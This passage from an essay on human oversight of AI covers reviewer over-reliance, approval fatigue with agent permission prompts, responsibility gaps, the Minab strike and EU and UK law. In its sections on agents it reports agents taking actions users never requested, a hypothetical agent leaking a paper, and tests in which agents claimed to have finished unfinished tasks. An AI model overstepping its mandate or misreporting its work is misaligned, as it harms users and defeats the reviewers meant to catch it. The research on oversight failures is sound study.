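*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations of an AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Suppose a program tells a lawyer that a contract allows early termination. If the explanation points to clause 14, the lawyer can read that clause. If it says that the wording resembles that of similar contracts, the lawyer has nothing to check but may still feel reassured. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by DHInsights (2026), explanations sometimes did more harm than good when primary care doctors and laypeople judged images of skin lesions.

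BIT's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), a study of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, tested AI advice that prompted people to reflect on their decisions. The advice could slow people down when their intuitive choice was flawed, though AI could also give them a plausible but faulty reason for a bad choice.

Another option is to tell reviewers how far to trust the output. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that their adviser had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with the well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent with the other. Members of the public changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 percent, so the information made almost no difference to them. The cadets responded sensibly given what they knew, but in the experiment the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. Such information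 improves decisions only if it is accurate and the reviewer uses it, and it can do harm when a system gives a wrong output with high confidence.

### Changing the job

Planting errors can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, and it might also help them catch more. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that reviewers who see a mistake every day have less reason to assume the system is always right. This evidence is indirect, because Lyell and Coiera compared systems of different reliability and did not test planted errors. Planting errors also carries risks, since reviewers might learn to spot the planted mistakes without getting better at catching real ones, or become so suspicious that they overturn more correct outputs.

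Limits on workload have a simpler justification, which is that reviewers need enough time to check each output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. A lower limit would have made a proper check possible, but would not have ensured that anyone did one. A reviewer with few outputs and nothing else to do may also face Bainbridge's problem of watching a display on which nothing happens.

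Faas and colleagues' participants preferred to review selectively. Some used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly, and others concentrated on borderline answers. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, and colleagues to discuss cases with. These are good reasons to give reviewers particular questions to answer instead of just a set of outputs to check. But the workshops explored how people experienced the work, and a more satisfying job won't necessarily lead to fewer errors. Some participants enjoyed concentrating on answers that were easy to grade, which may have needed review the least.

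Training looks promising in the West Point results, since the cadets had studied responsible use of AI and resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, without any advice, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist a recommendation. The surveys were also three years apart. Professional experience alone seems to offer little protection, given how the estate agents and Anthropic's analysts behaved, so training might work better if reviewers practised on the system's actual mistakes.

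Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, propose a different kind of training. Their "moral exercises" borrow from how early monastic communities made decisions. Participants consider an AI tool, write down recommendations for reducing its risks, and choose the one they think matters most. They then read their choices aloud in a circle, without comment, while everyone else takes notes. Each person also picks a recommendation made by someone else.

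Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of an Italian company, 20 people at a research workshop and 15 students. The employees rated the activity 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness, and the company used the results in developing its own AI assistant. Participants at the research workshop tended to rely on stock phrases such as "human in the loop", and Crafa and Scantamburlo thought these participants may have been only partly engaged. Nobody tested whether participants later caught more wrong outputs. The exercises seem better suited to a committee deciding whether to buy triage software, or where to set its thresholds, than to a nurse with three minutes for each patient.

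### Approving an agent's work step by step

An AI agent can ask its user for approval dozens or hundreds of times during one task. So many requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people approve because they are tired of being asked. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The survey answers are stronger evidence: 47.7 percent of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. One developer told the interviewers, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

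Many people still respond to risk. In the same survey, 76.6 percent said they looked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent did so when a request was unexpected. Others switch on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had done this, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. At half a minute each, 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes.

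Reading every approval prompt may not be enough, because a harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

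Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
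| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers caught many more unsafe requests when they could see what had already happened and what the user had originally allowed, but they took about twice as long and reported a heavier workload. Organising these facts around consequences seemed to help further, though the difference could be due to chance. It did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether or not the facts were organised this way. The volunteers worked for about 20 minutes, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because someone who sees one unsafe request a month has far more time to learn to trust the agent.

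Asking less often doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately, and some left the review to an AI model. Others set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

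The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who set them blocked a smaller share of the agent's unrequested actions than either of the other groups. About 60 percent of these actions went through, compared with about 40 percent when people had to approve each action separately. Of the 148 unrequested actions that the agent carried out under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 had run automatically. Some participants may have approved actions they hadn't requested because they liked what the agent proposed.

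Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. Yan interprets this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. But participants had little choice, because the spending, sending and deleting categories all included actions that the task required. Someone who wants an agent to buy a train ticket can't tell it never to spend money. A narrower rule, such as allowing only one ticket for Friday at no more than £60, would permit the purchase and block an unrequested hotel booking without another prompt.

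## Who answers for the decision

Suppose an AI agent asks to book a non-refundable hotel room that its user never requested, the user clicks "allow", and the agent books it. The user helped cause the booking and the developer may have to refund it, but it is unclear who is to blame. People use "responsible" to mean causing an outcome, having to compensate for it, or being to blame for it, so two people can agree that a reviewer is responsible and mean different things.

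The differences are clearer in a more serious case. A triage program recommends level 4 for a man with chest pain, a nurse confirms it, and he dies in the waiting room.

| Kind of responsibility | The question it answers | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Whose acts or omissions contributed to the death? | The nurse's, the software engineers', and perhaps those of the manager who left the shift short of staff |
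| Duty to prevent | Who had to guard against this kind of harm beforehand? | The nurse, for this patient; the hospital, for choosing and testing the program |
| Answerability | Whom can the man's widow rightly ask for reasons? | The nurse, about the confirmation; the hospital, about its use of the program |
| Blameworthiness | Who did wrong without an excuse? | Perhaps the nurse, if she ignored his grey face; perhaps nobody |
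| Liability | Who must pay compensation or accept a penalty? | Possibly the hospital, even if its directors did nothing wrong |

Causing harm, being to blame for it, and being liable for it are also separate in ordinary life. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but isn't to blame for it, and malpractice law can make a hospital pay for an employee's mistake.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish answerability from blame. An answerable person owes reasons to those with standing to ask for them. The nurse might justify her decision by showing that level 4 was right on the evidence. If the level was wrong, she might excuse the decision because a faulty monitor had shown a normal heart rhythm. She might also deny that the wait caused the death. She is open to blame only if no such answer succeeds, so the widow can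 ask for her reasons without accusing anyone.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers traditionally hold that a person can be blamed for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, enough to understand what was at stake. A reviewer who can only approve an AI's decisions may meet neither condition.

Suppose the nurse's screen shows a recommended level and a single button, "confirm". The level takes effect only when she presses it, so her click is one of the causes of the man's wait. But she has no control over how long he waits, because she can't use the button to get him seen sooner. If she doesn't press it, he has no level at all. If the screen also hides the readings behind the recommendation, and she has no time to look for them elsewhere, she lacks the knowledge as well.

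Few hospitals would build a screen that bare. More often the reviewer could have done something else, and it matters how realistic that alternative was. The nurse's ignorance is no excuse if the man's heart tracing was one tab away and she had time to open it, but it may be an excuse if she had 30 people waiting and a manager who complained about every delay.

A person can also be blamed for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but people still hold the driver responsible for it because the driver controlled the decision to drink, as Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) note in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*. By the same reasoning, it would be fair to blame a nurse who agreed to work with the one-button screen for what followed only if she could have refused and knew how the screen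 would work in practice. The manager who bought the screen usually meets those conditions better.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would open a responsibility gap. In outline, the argument runs:

1. We can fairly blame a person for what a machine does only if that person could control and foresee it.
2. A machine that learns from data sometimes does things that neither its makers nor its users could control or foresee.
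3. So for some of the harm that such machines do, we can fairly blame no person.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it can't bear responsibility.
5. If a human had done the same thing, we could have blamed that human.

Step 5 distinguishes a gap from a mere absence of blame. Nobody is to blame for an earthquake, but that isn't a gap, because people don't think a culprit is missing. Mainz and colleagues take step 5 from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich.

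Robert Sparrow used similar reasoning about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon kills soldiers trying to surrender, its programmers could not have predicted the choice, its commander did not make it, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

Critics reply that designers and deployers remain responsible. Step 2 is true of particular outputs, but blame often requires only that a person could foresee the kind of harm. Suppose a hospital treats 50,000 emergency patients a year, and its program gives one in 500 a dangerously low priority. The hospital can foresee about 100 such errors a year, even though it can't tell which patients they will affect. Ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness apply to people who impose risks like this. According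 to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, Köhler and colleagues think these standards cover the vast majority of supposed gaps.

This seems right about most cases, but not all. Suppose the hospital tested the program thoroughly and found that nurses working alone would have made 300 such errors a year, so adopting it was a good decision. One of the 100 remaining patients has blue lips, which any attentive nurse would have noticed. A nurse who missed them would have been at fault, but because the program missed them and the hospital had acted reasonably, nobody is to blame. The gap in blame therefore remains even when using the machine was justified.

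Mainz and colleagues see a benefit in this. They imagine a government choosing between officials and an equally accurate AI system to decide applications for financial aid. When an official wrongly refuses someone, the applicant goes without money and the official has done wrong. If the AI system makes the same mistake, the applicant suffers the same loss, but no official has done wrong. Mainz and colleagues hold that doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer even without punishment. For example, a parent whose daughter has been in a fight should hope that the other person started it, even if nobody will ever find out.

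The argument gives one reason in favour of gaps, and Mainz and colleagues accept that other reasons may outweigh it. That reason concerns the official's interests and does nothing for the applicant. But an applicant mostly wants the money, an explanation, and some assurance that it won't happen again. These require somebody who is liable and somebody who is answerable, even if no official is guilty.

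Maximilian Kiener, one of the philosophers behind the account of answerability above, thinks AI can produce an abundance of responsible people. Baum and colleagues explain that more responsibility for one person does not mean less for the others, so the hospital and the software company can each owe the widow a full account. She still faces the practical question of whom to ask first, which they call tractable. That may be optimistic, because the hospital and the software company could keep her waiting for years by referring her to each other, while both remain fully answerable in theory.

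Another reply is that somebody can accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Kiener's preferred version, in which people make themselves answerable, is more plausible. By signing a form, a medical director can take on a duty to explain and correct every triage error. But signing can't make someone guilty of an error they had no way to prevent. The acceptance also may not be given freely, since a hospital could make every new nurse sign.

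### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, a missile struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 175 people, most of them children. US military investigators concluded in preliminary findings that the United States had carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Because the US military was using AI in the war, the strike looks at first like a possible responsibility gap.

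Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably human. The newspaper reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with a Pentagon system called Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. According to Just Security, the inquiry was still considering whether an AI-assisted system had contributed. Public reports do not establish whether software singled out the school.

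In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The targeting platform contained alerts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that anyone who checked the target against old information would probably have found no sign that it wasn't military.

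If these accounts are right, the reviewers at the end of the process lacked knowledge, while whoever passed over the warnings had both knowledge and control. Blame would then belong further up, even if a reviewer approved the target. The public is also still owed an account of what happened. Egypt Independent reported that, according to lawmakers, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and US Central Command had held it since.

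### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people could prevent responsibility gaps by keeping systems under meaningful human control. They set two conditions for such control.

- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

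Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Suppose a hospital decides that patients who take blood thinners and have hit their heads should go ahead of others. Its triage program tracks that reason only if the priority levels it assigns change to match.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each output, so a program that sorts patients by itself could meet both. A hospital could also have a human in the loop without meaningful human control, if a nurse confirmed every level assigned by a program that doesn't reflect the hospital's priorities and that nobody there understands.

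It is harder to say which reasons the system should track. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to immediate reasons to brake or merge and still not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose objection Baum and colleagues discuss, thinks a system should track good reasons, whatever motivates its user. Otherwise, hiring software that reliably followed a racist recruiter's preferences would count as under meaningful control.

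But the same reason may apply to everyone. If a delay will kill a patient, the nurse, the vendor and a passing stranger all have a reason to act, so the software's response to that reason doesn't show which of them is responsible for the result. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons depend on a person's role. The nurse, for example, has a duty to this patient that the stranger lacks. The researchers accept that this limits their account to cases where somebody clearly has such a role.

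*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a recruiter who reviews a shortlist from a program that predicts "high performers" from the firm's past hiring records. She can override it, and the firm can name her as the person who signed. But she has never considered what "high performer" means or whether it is a good measure of merit. Walton, who founded a company that builds AI systems, thinks a responsible person must judge that standard as well as the shortlist.

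Walton's complaint is fair against a firm that treats a signature as proof of control. It is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because a recruiter who doesn't understand the program can't satisfy their tracing condition. But an engineer who does understand it might satisfy the condition, and may have assumed that the recruiters would define merit. The firm could then trace every decision to someone competent even though nobody had decided what counted as merit. The same can happen in a hospital that takes its triage thresholds from the vendor.

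### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they had little power to control. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software warned the employee at the wheel only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

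Some blame for the employee seems fair, since the employee had a duty to watch the road, could have braked, and was allegedly looking at a phone. But the people who designed the warning had far longer to think about it than the employee had to react, and they could have foreseen that someone with nothing to do would stop paying attention. If blame followed control and knowledge, much of it would have gone to the designers.

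Mainz and colleagues distinguish being responsible for an outcome from being held responsible for it. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when others hold them responsible for more than they are responsible for. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* quotes a 2019 Council of Europe study in which Karen Yeung warns that people placed in the loop risk becoming moral crumple zones. Supervisors may be reluctant to intervene, and then become "largely totemic humans" who take the blame for a system they only partly control. Developers and organisations that want to avoid responsibility can then scapegoat them.

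### Who feels responsible and whom the public blames

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how having a choice affects a reviewer's sense of responsibility. The 274 participants each watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For three of the four groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one.

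People with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the outcome. Having two options instead of six made no detectable difference. Participants in all four groups rated the developer about equally responsible, so those with a single option did not shift the blame to the developer.

The results fit the conditions of control and knowledge, but feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. In the last round, every action failed, so six buttons gave no more control than one, yet the people with six buttons felt more responsible. The earlier rounds may explain part of this. The single option had been correct in all nine, while people with more options made more mistakes, so many of them probably had earlier crashes to feel bad about.

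Only the group with one option made detectably better decisions than the group with six. So in this experiment, the design that made the drone safer also left the reviewer without a choice. Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, such as a useless second option that a company might add so that its staff keep feeling responsible. The option to reject every action was arguably also a pseudo-choice, since it could not save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

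A sense of responsibility may not lead to action either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* borrows the idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who took it to mean thinking ahead about how one's actions could affect others. The article describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over. Respondents said overall that they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong. A nurse could likewise sincerely say she is responsible for a patient and still not look up from the screen.

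Other people's judgements also help determine who ends up in a crumple zone. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments in which 780 people read about an AI triage program that wrongly rated a patient as low priority, and the patient then died. Participants judged the responsibility of the program, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital's board.

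In the first experiment, participants rated the nurse about the same whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only watched and could step in, although Baum and Laux consider these roles different in kind. Ratings of the nurse were very different when the system ran with nobody in or on the loop.

The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board modestly more when the system was badly designed, but the design had no significant effect on how they judged the nurse. This gives nurses some reason to worry that people won't make allowances for bad software, although participants were reacting to a short story, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence might be more discerning.

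### Whether some decisions are owed from a person

Susienka thinks that leaving a decision to a machine can wrong someone even when the decision is correct. She is concerned with life-changing decisions made by someone who already has duties towards the person affected, such as a judge or a doctor.

Susienka's argument starts from *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. She holds that someone who faces life in prison, or who is about to lose cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for that particular life. That person must also endorse the judgement as their own, which she calls bearing the moral weight. In her view, a judge who merely reads out a sentence chosen by a program doesn't bear that weight, and an AI system can't, because it lacks self-awareness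 and doesn't share human vulnerability.

Harcourt's case for human dignity concerned how people should treat one another but did not settle who should decide. Susienka fills that gap by holding that making the decision is part of treating the person properly.

She also thinks that people lose something when they hand over these decisions. A judge who has to impose a harsh penalty on the person in the dock has a reason to ask whether the law is right. If software imposes the penalty, that reason disappears, even if the software always gives the same sentences a judge would have given. This may be her best argument, because it doesn't depend on what machines are like inside, and comparing error rates would never reveal the loss.

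Other parts of Susienka's argument are weaker. She writes that people deserve a judgement about their own case, and that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability. But a patient who learns that nine in ten people with her condition die without surgery has learned something important about her own situation, and a good doctor would tell her. Human decisions also often lack the recognition that Susienka describes. A judge who settles a man's bail in two minutes may hardly look at him, so her argument supports giving officials more time as much as it supports keeping machines out.

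The most serious objection to requiring human decisions is the harm to people whom humans judge wrongly. Suppose that among 10,000 defendants, judges would jail 300 who should have gone free and a program would jail 200, while both would release the same number of dangerous people. A rule that only judges may decide would wrongly jail 100 more people so that a person would bear responsibility for every case. Defendants who could choose beforehand would have to weigh having a human decide against an extra 1 percent risk of wrongful imprisonment. Some would accept the risk, but many would not, and being jailed by mistake is also an indignity. If prejudice causes the judges' extra errors, those errors will also fall mostly on groups that courts already treat badly.

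Susienka concedes much of this. She would let people choose an AI judge, for instance because their country's courts have a history of bias. She accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, and she wants public debate to settle which decisions require a person. She still claims that something of value is lost when a machine decides, which is plausible but doesn't show how many wrongful imprisonments would be worth accepting to keep it. The claim is strongest where people and machines are about equally accurate or where there is no agreed right answer, as with the length of a prison sentence, and weakest for reading a medical scan.

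Susienka doubts that having software advise and a person decide is an adequate compromise, because reviewers under pressure seldom override the software. By her own standard, though, a judge who studies the recommendation and tests it against the case before adopting it has borne the weight of the decision, unlike one who only clicks "confirm".

### When nobody can review each act

AI agents raise a further difficulty because they act too often for a person to decide each time. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group who has an agent sort her messages, draft replies and decline meetings dozens of times an hour. If she approved every action, she might as well write the emails herself. But the agent could go wrong in ways she wouldn't see by looking at any single action. It may decline each meeting because it clashes with something important, yet over a week most of the refusals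 may go to students who need supervision and tend to ask at short notice.

Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise much of her control beforehand, which they call *anticipatory oversight*. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. After the agent has worked for a while, she looks for patterns in what it did and revises the instructions. When she finds the neglected students, she might tell it to put supervision ahead of interviews and to ask her before refusing a student a second time.

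In Yan's experiment, people who set permission rules in advance blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than people who were asked to approve each action, which gives some reason for caution. Those rules were crude, and richer instructions, revised repeatedly, might work better. They would also take much more effort, and Baum and colleagues, whose account is philosophical, do not test whether busy people would keep it up.

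The account also requires software that can take in reasons and exceptions as well as flat rules, keep records that a person can realistically read, and act on revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would make inspection much harder. They advise postponing the use of a high-risk agent if effective oversight depends on these capacities and current systems lack them.

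Suppose the group leader does all this conscientiously, and the agent still leaks a colleague's unpublished paper in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she isn't to blame but still owes the colleague an account. They call this *strict moral answerability*, by analogy with legal offences that require no intention or negligence. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Kiener replies that taking precautions is itself a way of responding to those reasons. The group leader had that opportunity when she wrote the agent's instructions, though not at the moment of the leak.

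The reply works well for someone who chose to use the agent and benefits from it, but less well for an assistant whose employer chose the agent and dictated most of the instructions. Unless the employer had to answer first, the assistant could become a crumple zone in all but name. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators limit what a user can write, but their account covers a single person in charge and leaves institutions and groups of agents for later work.

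When something goes wrong, the written instructions help show who was at fault. If the group leader never mentioned confidentiality, or never looked at the records, the fault is hers. If she clearly asked for confidentiality and the agent ignored her instruction, the provider is responsible. But the people affected need some way to ask about the decision. A student who receives a polite refusal may not know that an agent wrote it, or that a dozen other students received one the same week.

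## What legislation demands of the human reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people some right to ask about a decision that a machine made about them. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that change a person's legal position or affect them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone.

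### What takes a decision out of Article 22

An organisation may make a solely automated decision of this kind if it needs the decision for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The article does not apply to decisions that are not solely automated.

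An organisation that wants to avoid the legal limits on decisions made by software alone therefore has a reason to add a person. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, that person's involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a nurse confirms every triage level with one click, without reading it, the decisions may still count in law as made by software alone.

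Regulators apply nearly the same test when someone uses the right to human intervention. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes European guidance that the person reviewing the decision needs "appropriate authority and capability" to change it. In 2019 the ICO added that reviewers should feel confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidance from the Dutch regulator that requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority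 when a case warrants it.

The ICO sensibly doesn't count high rates of agreement with the AI against reviewers, as long as the organisation can show that they looked at the decisions. The tests come close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, since authority is a form of causal power and competence is a form of epistemic access. They don't specify how much time a reviewer should have or how many cases a day are too many.

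The Dutch regulator's fine against Uber involved a simpler failing, because it found that no human had reviewed the decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some drivers with persistently low ratings. Uber has appealed and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts that the French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020, so the fine took about six years even without any human review to assess. A case against a company with hundreds of inattentive reviewers could take longer, because the regulator would have to find out how they worked.

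### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

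After the ruling, it is harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process, because the score still determines the result if a loan officer nearly always follows it. But the ruling also makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the score. One bank might treat it as one factor among ten, while another refuses everyone below a fixed number, and the agency may not know which approach a bank takes.

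In February 2025 the same court held that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied. A company that considers this a trade secret must put its claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer. A rejected applicant could therefore know more about how a system works than the reviewer who confirmed its output.

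### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that say whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

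Failing the test of meaningful human involvement has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British organisation may usually automate a significant decision if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond, gives them access to a human who can intervene, and lets them contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. An organisation whose reviewers only click "confirm" therefore isn't necessarily breaking the law, but it owes people these safeguards and may wrongly withhold them if it mistakes the clicking for meaningful involvement.

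The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who has a reject button but never considers using it would meet this standard. Parliament therefore requires something close to evaluation under the general rule, but only something close to approval from the intelligence services.

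ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft published in March, gives the regulator's current view of the new law. Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026) lists four conditions in the draft for meaningful involvement: the reviewer must act while the outcome can still change, have the power to change it, be suitably trained and consider the relevant data. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently, so they seem to need the help.

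### What the AI Act requires of designers and employers

Data protection law addresses whether a person really took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the system and the workplace so that people can take part. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and emergency triage. Annex I covers products, such as medical devices, in which AI can serve as a safety component.

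Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the aim of that oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* reproduces. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14* summarises what the Regulation requires the design to let the overseer do:

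- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor how it is working;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, as *EU AI Act human oversight* notes. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs.

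Most of the list describes knowledge and power that a provider can help supply, but no interface can ensure awareness of automation bias. Even experienced professionals, like the estate agents in the pricing experiment, can fail to notice what has influenced them. An on-screen warning might meet the legal requirement without changing what reviewers do.

A larger gap is that Article 14 mostly covers what a system's design allows reviewers to do, so a provider could comply fully even if reviewers never read an output. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions in policing and border control. For other systems, "necessary support" in Article 26 is the phrase most likely to cover time and workload,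 but courts have not yet decided how much support is necessary.

### When these duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of either article. *Article 14*, published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, shows the text after the change.

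| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

"Older" means that the provider put the system on the market, or somebody began using it, before the duties took effect. One early sale also exempts later copies of the same model. If a provider first sells a hiring program in November 2027, a private company could buy it in 2029, and neither would have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 until the design changed significantly. The GDPR would still apply.

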